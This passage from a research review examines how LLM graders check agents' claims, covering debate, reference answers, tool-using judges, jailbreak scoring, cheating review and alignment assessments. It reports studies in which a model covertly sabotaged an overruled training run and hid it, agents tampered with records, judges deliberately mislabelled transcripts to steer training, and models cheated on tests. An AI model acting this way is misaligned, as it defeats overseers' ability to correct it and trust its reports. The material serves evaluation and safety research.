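| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Three of the ten changes are statistically significant, all of them improvements. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. Debate didn't significantly help any of the three small open models, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without an assigned belief. The abstract's word, "mixed", describes these results better than the title does.

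The comparison with people is also uneven. The people held their own beliefs, while the models with similar starting accuracy had been told to adopt a perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first part of that instruction. Without an assigned belief, the commercial models were right so often at the start that they had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right 79% of the time after a debate that made it less accurate, well above the human judges. The study therefore gives some evidence that debate corrects people's mistakes more reliably than it corrects models' mistakes, but not that people are better judges.

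Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information that the judge lacks. That would fit the early experiments with hidden passages and explain why a critic no better than its judge was useless in the May 2026 study. However, the judge in that study could test a critic's objection against the code or the example grids. In the October 2026 study, the judges could test the arguments only against their own knowledge, so they could only decide which unchecked claims sounded more likely.

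### When the objection is wrong

Adding a critic creates the opposite risk, that the judge will reject a right answer because of a bad objection. This risk depends on how many claims are true. Suppose 95 of 100 claims are true, and a good critic objects to 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. It will object to about 9.5 true claims and 4.5 false ones, so a judge that always sided with the critic would be wrong in about two thirds of the disputed cases.

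Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how readily models abandon their answers when challenged. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. The researchers then challenged each model with a different answer from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the challenging answer was correct.

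Some challenges included the other model's full reasoning, some included part of it, and some gave only its answer. Other challenges imitated a casual user, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" and suggesting another option. In a separate condition, the model saw both answers side by side, without a challenge to respond to, and judged which was more accurate.

Models were more likely to adopt an opposing answer when a user raised it in a follow-up than when the models compared both answers side by side. They adopted it more often when the challenge included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. Casual feedback also swayed them more than a formal critique, even when the casual feedback gave little or no justification.

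Yielding was sometimes correct, since about half of the challenges in this experiment were right. Kim and Khashabi therefore define separate rates for how often a model abandons a right answer and how often it abandons a wrong one. A good judge would have a low rate for right answers and a high rate for wrong ones. The experiment tested models that are now old, and they were defending their own answers, so it is only indirect evidence about current graders. It does suggest that a grader should see an answer and the objection to it together before giving a verdict, which is how Elasky and colleagues presented them.

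Models also change their answers to agree with one another. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%. Minority judges assigned the right belief were more confident than those assigned the wrong one, but they changed their answer somewhat more often. The difference in how often they changed it may be noise, and it ran the other way in panels that mixed different models and personas.

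In the May study, wrong objections did little harm to the successful judges. The Qwen3.5-122B critic disputed about 5% of correct answers, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected about the same share of correct answers in debate as in consultancy. Wrong objections were rarer on the ARC puzzles than on code, perhaps because anyone can check a proposed rule against the example grids, while a false account of what a program does can look convincing.

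In one such case, a critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that lowered a counter, and concluded that the program gave the wrong output. The solver pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same faulty trace. In another case, the solver and the critic both described correctly how a program worked, but the judge claimed that it overwrote the last item in a list, which the line just above the supposed bug prevented. The judge's prompt required a concrete failing input before it could reject a program, and the judge supplied one by inventing the program's output. Running either program on the disputed input would have settled the matter.

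## What changes when the grader must check claims against evidence?

A grader that can run a disputed program can check what the program does instead of deciding whose account of it sounds better. It can also check undisputed claims by working out what evidence would show that each one is true and then looking for it.

### A checking procedure for one report

Suppose an online shop has been charging customers twice when they double-click "Pay". The owner asks a coding agent to fix the bug and refund everyone affected. The agent reports: "I fixed the double charge and added a test for it. All 212 tests pass. I refunded the 38 affected customers. I kept the old payment function because the mobile app still uses it."

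The grader first splits the report into claims that can be true or false separately. The sentence about refunds contains one claim that 38 refunds went through and another that the fault affected only 38 customers. The last sentence also contains two claims, one about the mobile app and one about the agent's reason for keeping the function.

Before looking at any evidence, the grader writes down which observation would settle each claim. Otherwise it may make do with whatever the report supplies, such as a pasted line stating that the tests passed. The observation should come from a source that the agent could not have written or altered. The grader then obtains each observation and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled:

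| Claim | Observation that would settle it | What the grader finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The double charge no longer happens | Send the same payment twice to a test copy of the shop | One charge | Supported |
| The new test covers the fault | Run it on the old code, where it should fail | It passes | Contradicted |
| All 212 tests pass | Rerun them on a clean copy | All 212 pass | Supported |
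| 38 refunds went through | Query the payment company's records | 38 completed refunds | Supported |
| The fault affected only 38 customers | Query the shop's database for double charges | 41 customers | Contradicted |
| The mobile app still uses the old function | Search the app's code | The grader has no access to it | Unsettled |
| That is why the agent kept the function | None available | – | Unsettled |

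The grader scores the work only at this point. The owner asked the agent to fix the fault and refund every affected customer. The agent fixed the fault, but three customers have not received refunds, so the second part fails. A grader that took the number 38 from the report and checked only those refunds would have passed this part, which is another case of frame inheritance. The grader should therefore also turn the task into claims to check, such as "every affected customer has received a refund".

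The evaluator has to decide in advance how to treat unsettled claims, which the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. Counting them as failures discourages agents from explaining themselves, because an agent would score better by leaving such claims out. Ignoring them lets agents make false claims without penalty when the grader cannot check them. A reasonable compromise is to report unsettled claims separately and withhold a pass only when something the task required remains unsettled.

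Advani's checklist also made judges go through a task point by point, but it didn't improve their average. Those judges could only reread the trajectory, whereas this procedure brings in new information.

### Choosing the right observation

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, tried a small version of this procedure on AITRAP, an online platform they run for AI agents. A coordinating agent repairs the platform's code and announces each fix to the other agents. From 179 announcements, Lei and Lei extracted 10 claims that a particular change was in a particular file. They found the change in the named file for six claims and reported a 40% failure rate.

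The code existed in all four failures, so none of them shows that the agent invented a fix. In two cases, the code was in a different file from the one named. In the third, the file name was right, but the file was in a folder that the search had not covered. In the fourth, Lei and Lei later found the code within the search area and could not reproduce their own "fail" verdict. A wrong file name is still a false claim and could mislead another agent that relied on it. But failing to find code in a search that skipped folders doesn't show that a claim is false, just as a missing entry in an incomplete log doesn't.

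Another of their checks shows that an observation can be irrelevant to the claim. A claim passed if the file was last modified at or after the time of the announcement, and three claims failed. An agent that makes a fix and then announces it would normally leave an earlier modification date, so an honest report could easily fail. Any unrelated later edit would turn that failure into a pass.

The sample is also tiny: with 4 failures in 10, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 12% to 74%. Even the six successes don't show that the fixes work, because Lei and Lei checked their own system, one of them operates the announcing agent, and they read the code without running it.

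### When the measure of success is hidden

A judge can follow a careful procedure and still fail if it lacks the observation it needs. Park and Choi (2026) examined this problem in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, using an agent that repeatedly edited a website to increase signups. In each cycle, the agent made a change, an evaluator accepted or rejected it, and accepted changes stayed on the site.

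A program simulated visitors and counted how many signed up. The count depended on whether the site had a clear sign-up button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. Neither the agent nor the judge could see the count. The judge was a stronger model than the agent, and it read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to require evidence and reject by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions could reduce signups.

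For comparison, Park and Choi ran a second task in which success was visible in the files. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge received these requirements.

Their main measure is the progress-mirage rate:

progress-mirage rate = accepted changes that brought no improvement / all accepted changes

"No improvement" means that the measured result stayed the same or got worse. Each evaluator handled three runs of six cycles on each task, with these average rates:

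| Evaluator | Signups, hidden count | Five requirements, visible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Separate judge | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The agent's verdict stayed near 0.5 because the agent checked nothing. On the signup task, it claimed an improvement in every cycle, so its rate is the share of its changes that didn't help.

The judge's 0.44 rests on very few cases. The published rates imply that it accepted 9 of 18 changes, 4 of which had reduced signups. It therefore wrongly accepted 4 of the 10 changes that brought no improvement and wrongly rejected 3 of the 8 improvements, which gives a discriminability of about 0.6 and a criterion close to zero. Unlike most of the judges in JUPE, it wasn't lenient, but it was about as poor as they were at telling good changes from bad ones.

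The judge's mistakes were often reasonable. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean simplification, but the larger page reduced signups by 23. The judge could tell from the files how large the page was, but not how much size mattered to the simulated visitors.

Park and Choi conclude that what the evaluator can see matters more than how capable it is. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty. Counting five listed features is much easier than predicting how visitors will react. A cleaner test would keep the signup task and show the judge the signup count in half of the runs. The size of the gap also depends on the simulator, whose designers chose how much each feature mattered.

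They also changed the definition of the rate they had committed to when planning the study, which they disclose. The original definition counted only accepted changes that had exactly no effect. It would have given every evaluator a rate of zero on the signup task, because all the unhelpful changes the evaluators accepted there did harm. The new definition makes more sense.

In another condition, the system accepted a change only if the hidden count rose. This made the progress-mirage rate zero by definition, so the site's final signup count is more informative. From an average of 33 signups, the site reached 113 with this rule, 87 with the judge and 77 with the agent's own verdict. It reached 110 with a rule under which the agent saw only whether its change was accepted, not the numbers. Each condition had three runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

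A measured outcome can also be the wrong one to check. In one cycle, the agent removed the email confirmation step for new users. Signups rose by 7, but the judge rejected the change because it would add unverified accounts. The study counts this as the judge's error, though a site owner might well have agreed with the judge.

### Reference answers

When a question has a known answer, the simplest evidence to give a grader is that answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, a judge had to pick the right answer from a pair containing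 one right and one wrong answer, then do so again with the order reversed.

Because each judge had also answered the questions itself, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives two judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
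|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it got right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it could not answer correctly. Using its own answer as the reference made its judgments worse, because it compared both candidates with its own mistake. This fits the JUPE result that answering the question first helped mainly the judges that could answer it correctly. With an expert's answer as the reference, GPT-4o judged these questions nearly as well as the ones it could answer.

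A weaker judge with a good reference can therefore beat a stronger one without it. When judges marked one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with the expert's answer reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had itself answered correctly and 0.56 on those it had answered wrongly. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o without a reference were 0.46 and 0.16. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results for exam grading: small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones as long as they had the marking scheme. Nearly all of the scheme's value came from the official answer.

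The reference answer has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. They then gave judges references that people had deliberately altered to contain a mistake. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with an altered one, mostly because they rejected right answers that didn't match. Once people had confirmed that GPT-4o's own answers were right, those answers worked almost as well as references as the experts' did (0.61 against 0.69), so an evaluator can have experts check references instead of writing them all.

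These judges are old, and newer ones can answer more of the questions themselves. The experts also had the reference solutions when they marked the answers, which may have raised their agreement with judges that had the same solutions.

### What a missing reference does to leniency

Other studies suggest that judges without a reference are too generous rather than too strict, a distinction that kappa doesn't show. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a small Gemini model graded 570 computer-science exams. Its grades averaged 1.78 points below those of human graders when it had the reference solution and 3.30 points above them when it didn't. Researchers who tested judges in three languages reported in July 2026 that the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit without a reference. Adding one changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, generally toward the human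 verdicts.

A judge that has a reference answer can reject correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrong rejections occurred because the references didn't list every correct answer. The judge's acceptances were good evidence of whether an answer was right, much better than its rejections.

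The problem grows when a task has many acceptable outputs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how different kinds of evidence affect a judge's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong items it catches and the share of right items it passes. For questions with a single answer, a judge scored 0.645 with no evidence, 0.852 with the relevant background text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the last gain is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. The share of made-up answers the judge caught rose only from 85.0% with the background text to 88.2% with the reference.

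On another task, the judge had to find errors in text based on an article. When given a reference text instead of the article, it scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored with no evidence. The reference was only one of many good ways to write the text, and the judge seemed to flag correct sentences because they were not in it, though the increase in false alarms was borderline significant.

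A judge may also ignore its reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges ignore a wrong reference in a few cases and grade the answer correctly. The same tendency could lead a judge to reject a correct reference that conflicts with its training, such as one that reflects a recent change in a law.

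### Graders that gather their own evidence

Most work by agents has no reference answer, and the evaluator may not know in advance which records the grader will need. A grader with tools can look for them. You and colleagues describe this as a loop:

s(t+1) = u(s(t), a(t), o(t))

ŷ = g(s(T))

At step t, the grader has a record s(t) of what it has found. It takes an action a(t), such as opening a file, receives an observation o(t), and uses the function u to update the record. After the last step, T, the function g turns the record into a verdict ŷ. In the shop example, s(T) is the completed table and g is the scoring rule.

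Among the 34 tool-using judges that You and colleagues classified, the most common tools are code execution and document search. Some judges follow fixed rules, such as running code whenever an answer contains a program. Others search only when their evidence seems weak, or choose each check based on the previous result.

It is hard to say how much the tools help. You et al. compared five judges that used tools or multi-step checking with three reasoning models that used neither. On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs that tests for subtle errors, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored highest at 83.7%. The reasoning models scored between 70.4% and 73.9%, and the other four judges between 50.2% and 66.9%. On JudgeBench, which also has pairs with a correct choice, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best reasoning model 67.7%.

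This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges also differed in their underlying models and training. It also used fixed pairs of responses, many of which can be judged without looking anything up. A fair test would have the same model grade the same agent reports with and without tools, and would include claims that can only be checked against an outside record.

The clearest gains come from studies that changed only the evidence given to the judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* includes 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but that were labeled wrong based on the references. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while judges given facts retrieved from other sources scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

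Every check adds cost and delay, and the delays accumulate when one check has to wait for another. You et al. give no figures for the cost or delay, but note that they limit the use of such graders during training and in live moderation. They also list new kinds of error. The grader may check the wrong claim, retrieve a poor source or misread a result, and if it stores the mistake, it may repeat it in later cases. A verdict based on such a mistake will look better supported than one based on reading alone. A grader that can run code or open web pages may also follow malicious instructions in what it reads, or alter the system it is supposed to inspect.

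A judge can observe the evidence correctly and still give the wrong mark, as with the judge that deferred to an expert about a database migration it had checked itself. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests the step from observation to mark separately. The judge receives one requirement and a long output from an agent, then decides whether the output meets the requirement.

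### Which claims can a check settle?

To save money, an evaluator might let a model decide which claims a simple program can settle and which need a judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can make that decision. Its example is a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. If the evaluator wrongly leaves that question to a program, it may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will assess whether the firm disclosed the material ones.

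Rhodes broke rules into separate conditions and asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B whether a fixed procedure could check each one or whether it needed judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial regulation. Llama misclassified 37% of the conditions that needed judgment as checkable, while GPT-4o misclassified 74% of the checkable ones as needing judgment.

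All four models overstated what a program could check in a set of 73 conditions for an AI agent that handles credit. Of the conditions that needed judgment, Opus called 29% checkable and GPT-4o 71%, with the other two models in between. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later called 92% of them checkable. He suggests that these conditions look mechanical because they name data fields, such as "customer_consent_logged".

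The agent sets that field to "true", so the field has the same weakness as the self-recorded approvals that Zhao describes. Rhodes therefore accepts a check only if it reads records that the agent cannot write. In the shop example, the check could read the payment company's list of refunds, but not a "refunded" column that the agent fills in.

The percentages for the credit agent are uncertain because only 24 of the 73 conditions counted as needing judgment. For 20 of those, the firm's rules require both a fixed check and a judge. Counting these as needing judgment makes sense because a program alone would not be enough, but without them only four conditions remain. A language model labeled the regulations, although Rhodes found similar disagreement among the models on 53 rules that a person had sorted.

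Having several models decide together helped only partly. All four called 41 of the credit agent's conditions checkable, but 7 of those (17%) needed judgment. Rhodes then had a model write the check for each condition and tested, for instance, whether the check's result changed when the relevant record changed. This method approved 20 conditions, 3 of them (15%) wrongly. It made fewer errors mostly because it approved fewer conditions. A check can also pass all of these tests and cover only part of a rule. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the program written for it tested only one.

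Neither a program nor a judge can settle a claim if there is no record of the fact it describes. For example, no record shows why the coding agent kept the old payment function. The agent's written reasoning may mention the mobile app, but that is another statement by the agent.

An evaluator can still learn something about the agent's reasons by repeating the task under different conditions. If the agent keeps the old function just as often when the shop has no mobile app, the app is probably not why it usually keeps the function. This is evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but it doesn't settle the claim about this particular run.

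## How far do safety evaluations depend on claims that nobody checked?

Developers use safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. A grader that accepts a false claim in such an evaluation can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the evaluation measures:

| Evaluation | What the grader usually reads | A claim it might accept | Effect if the claim is false |
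|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak scoring | A harmful request and the model's answer | "These instructions work" | The model looks more dangerous |
| Alignment assessment | The transcript of a simulated task | "The run went as approved" | The model looks safer |
| Review for cheating | The transcript and the intended solution | "I worked this out myself" | The model looks more capable |
| Deception test | A dialogue and the relevant records | "Our policy rules out a refund" | The model looks more honest |

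### Jailbreak scoring

Researchers rate a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets the model to help. The grader can assess whether an answer sounds like harmful help, but it can rarely check whether the instructions would work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites several studies of this problem. Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025) found that many apparent jailbreak successes were made up or useless in practice, and that judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes give deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers. Such an answer is in effect a false claim to be harmful, and a grader that accepts the claim inflates the attack success rate.

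The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* mostly measures errors other than accepting unchecked claims. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People rated the answers flagged by StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or higher counted as harmful. Because the ratings measured compliance, the audit counted a judge as correct when it accepted a useless recipe offered in earnest. The judges' false positives were therefore answers that people saw as refusals or evasions. Some of those may have promised instructions and then given none, which would be a false claim that a careful reader could catch, but the audit doesn't count them separately.

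Four other judges then classified the same answers. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, they did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. For answers by Llama-3.1-8B, for example, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

"Near chance" describes a filtered sample, though. Suppose a judge correctly recognises 900 plain refusals and can only guess on 100 doubtful answers. It is right 95% of the time overall, but an audit that keeps only the doubtful answers will put it at 50%. The audit's result still matters because the doubtful answers largely determine the attack success rate. Of the 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, people apparently considered 5,205 harmless. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.)

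False positives inflate measured success rates most when an attack makes many attempts, because evaluators usually count a success if the judge flags any one of them. Suppose a model never complies with a request, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. An attack with 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of counting as a success. In one comparison in the audit, the attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

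The correction multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. It cannot account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both kinds of error on 596 answers from the validation set of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao used the majority view. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which its developers had trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose models that Gao prompted to act as judges. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published precision and recall:

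| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The same answers could produce an attack success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Multiplying a judge's rate by its precision lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. But it also lowers Phi-3.5-mini's rate from 36% to 29%, which makes it less accurate. The corrected rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of harmful answers the judge catches, so it is accurate only when the judge misses very few of them.

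The general-purpose judges erred mainly by missing real harm. Accepting a useless answer as harmful would cause the opposite error, so it can explain at most a small part of their mistakes. It might explain why the HarmBench classifier flagged some of the roughly 52 harmless answers that it did, but Gao did not sort these errors by cause.

These results provide little evidence about the best current judges. Gao used small models with untuned prompts, allowed only one-word verdicts, and cut each answer off after 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so the judge could not see any harmful content after that point.

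An answer can also falsely claim to be harmless. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that a judge may rate a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. This error makes the model look safer. An overall error rate can't show how often judges accept either kind of claim, and neither audit measured this separately. A direct test would use pairs of answers with the same confident framing, one with correct technical content and one with content that experts know to be wrong. The difference in how often the judge flagged them would show how well it detects wrong content despite the framing.

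### Alignment assessments

In an alignment assessment, a model faces simulated situations where it could act against the wishes of the people it works for. Another model then reads the transcript and classifies what happened. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran such simulations with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. They searched for serious failures in models from six companies and chose their case studies by reading transcripts themselves.

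In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team wanted to remove some of a model's internal representations during training. Gemini objected, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then planted a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the approved data. The run finished normally but removed nothing, and Gemini reported that the run had completed successfully with no operational errors.

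That was literally true, so a grader that read only the report would have found no false statement in it. Gemini deceived by omission. The project lead then challenged the claim that the run was routine, asking whether it had used the approved data and whether the summary omitted any local changes, and Gemini admitted what it had done. Lynch and colleagues write that without those questions, the team would have released the model believing that the procedure had worked.

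Gemini also wrote that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the transcript supports this one. Before planting the file, Gemini had reasoned that cancelling the job openly would fail and that it should "intervene subtly".

To estimate how often this happens, Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts. It found covert sabotage in 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs, one of Kimi K2.6's, and none of the other ten models'. GPT-5.5 had an easier task than a manager who sees only the report, because it read each complete transcript, including the actions that a misleading report would leave out.

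The published error bars reflect chance variation between runs but not the judge's mistakes, as Lynch and colleagues point out. Even with a perfect judge, a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%, using the same kind of interval. An imperfect judge adds uncertainty. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, it found only about 60% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports. If the judge here caught covert sabotage at that rate, a model that sabotaged two runs would appear to have sabotaged none 16% of the time. The transcripts are public, so other researchers can check how often GPT-5.5 was wrong.

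A well-chosen criterion can make the grader less dependent on what people and models say. In another scenario, a startup founder asks an agent to remove a $35,000 transfer to himself from a company file, saying it is an outdated entry from a planning exercise. A grader that accepted this explanation would treat the deletion as tidying up. Lynch and colleagues told the judge to count any change to a lasting company record that could hide evidence against the founder. The judge could identify such changes from what the agent did to the files. By this measure, the number of runs in which agents tampered with records ranged from 0 of 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to all 20 for DeepSeek V4.

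GPT-5.5 also judged its own transcripts in this scenario, and found tampering in 13 of 20. It showed no sign of leniency towards itself, but a second judge from another company would make the comparison more reliable. Business Standard reports that Anthropic lists favouring models from the same company among the known faults of LLM judges.

### Judges that give a label they know is wrong

A judge can return the wrong label without believing anything false in the transcript. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction for ethical reasons, such as a request to help with an experiment meant to distress AI models. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers kept the transcripts fixed and changed one sentence in the prompt, which stated how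 developers would use the label. Each judge gave 90 verdicts per version:

| Judge | "Non-compliant" examples used to discourage the behaviour | "Compliant" examples used to discourage it | No stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, wrong labels | 85.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, wrong labels | 74.4% | 3.3% | – |

In the first version, the correct label would have trained future models not to refuse. The judges often acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning, then chose the wrong label to prevent that training. Judges from other companies did this far less often (for example, 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6). But the researchers had selected refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the gap doesn't show that other judges are generally more reliable.

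In a table of verdicts, this error would look the same as false acceptance, but better evidence about the transcript wouldn't fix it. Under a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7% of cases, but it gave no valid label in another 75.6%, mostly because it declined to. When Lynch and colleagues instead kept the original definition and added an explicit option to decline, Claude judges mostly declined, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases.

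Like Advani's test with rewritten closing messages, this experiment changes only the wording. But it changed a sentence in the judge's instructions, not in the material the judge graded, so it doesn't measure whether the judge accepts unchallenged claims. An alignment assessment could measure this by varying only the agent's final report, from a full admission to a false assurance.

### What a clean assessment supports

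Developers combine alignment assessments with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe undiscovered misalignment. It bases that claim on an alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models. It argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm. It lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

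The safety argument rests on several kinds of evidence, so an error by one unreliable grader in the alignment assessment would weaken one kind and leave others in place. But if Anthropic's experience with earlier models comes partly from assessments by similar graders, that experience and the alignment assessment could share the same mistakes.

A clean result, like a critic's silence, is more reassuring when the assessment is more likely to catch a misaligned model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of severe hidden misalignment. If the assessment catches half of such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.6%. If it catches 90% of them, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

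Developers can estimate how often graders catch misbehaviour by planting known examples in test transcripts, but misbehaviour nobody has thought of may be harder to catch. A clean assessment is therefore good evidence that the graders found no severe misalignment in the scenarios tested, but weaker evidence that none exists.

### Cheating in capability tests

Models sometimes pass a capability test by cheating, for example by finding the answer instead of working it out. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested how often models take a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg doesn't describe how Gray Swan decided which runs counted as shortcuts.

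If nobody notices the cheating, the model looks more capable than it is, and in a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, it also looks more dangerous. But if a reviewer wrongly flags an honest solution and the evaluator throws it out, the test understates what the model can do.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it used three language models as reviewers. Each one receives:

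- a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and a category for anything else
- the transcript, including the model's messages, its tool calls and the responses to them
- the original score and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug

For each suspected case, a reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also flag cases where the cheating led directly to a pass. CAISI combines the reviewers' scores and reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

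This design gives the reviewers much of the evidence that other graders lack. They can check an agent's claim to have solved a problem against its earlier tool calls, and its solution against the intended one. The message numbers also let a person check a flag quickly. An ambiguous transcript could still mislead the reviewers, as when an agent opens a web page, says that it needs the documentation, and finds a worked solution there. The original score might also influence them, since a passing score suggests that the work was sound.

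Averaging the confidences could hide a correct warning, as averaging scores could for the AI reviewers of research papers. If a reviewer that reports no cheating counts as zero, and only one of the three reports cheating, with a confidence of 10, the average is 3.3, which is below the cut-off. Having people check every case that any reviewer flags with high confidence would take more of their time but miss fewer of these warnings.

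In its description of the tool, CAISI doesn't say how often people confirmed the tool's flags or whether the agent's explanations sway the reviewers. Checking only flagged transcripts would leave the tool's misses uncounted, as in the jailbreak audit, so people would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### Deception tests

A deception test has to show that a statement is false and that the model knew it was false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces the benchmark KnownLieBench, which gives its grader good evidence that a statement is false and partial evidence that the model knew.

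KnownLieBench casts 18 models as customer-service agents for companies that would profit from denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the policy entitles the customer to. They score the conversation for deception only if the model answered correctly, so a denial can't be due to ignorance.

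GPT-5.1 is then given the policy and the customer's record and judges the whole dialogue. To report a lie, it must quote the false claim, and a program counts the lie only if the quotation matches something the agent said. The program takes the final outcome from the state of the environment, so an agent gets no credit for merely saying that it issued a refund.

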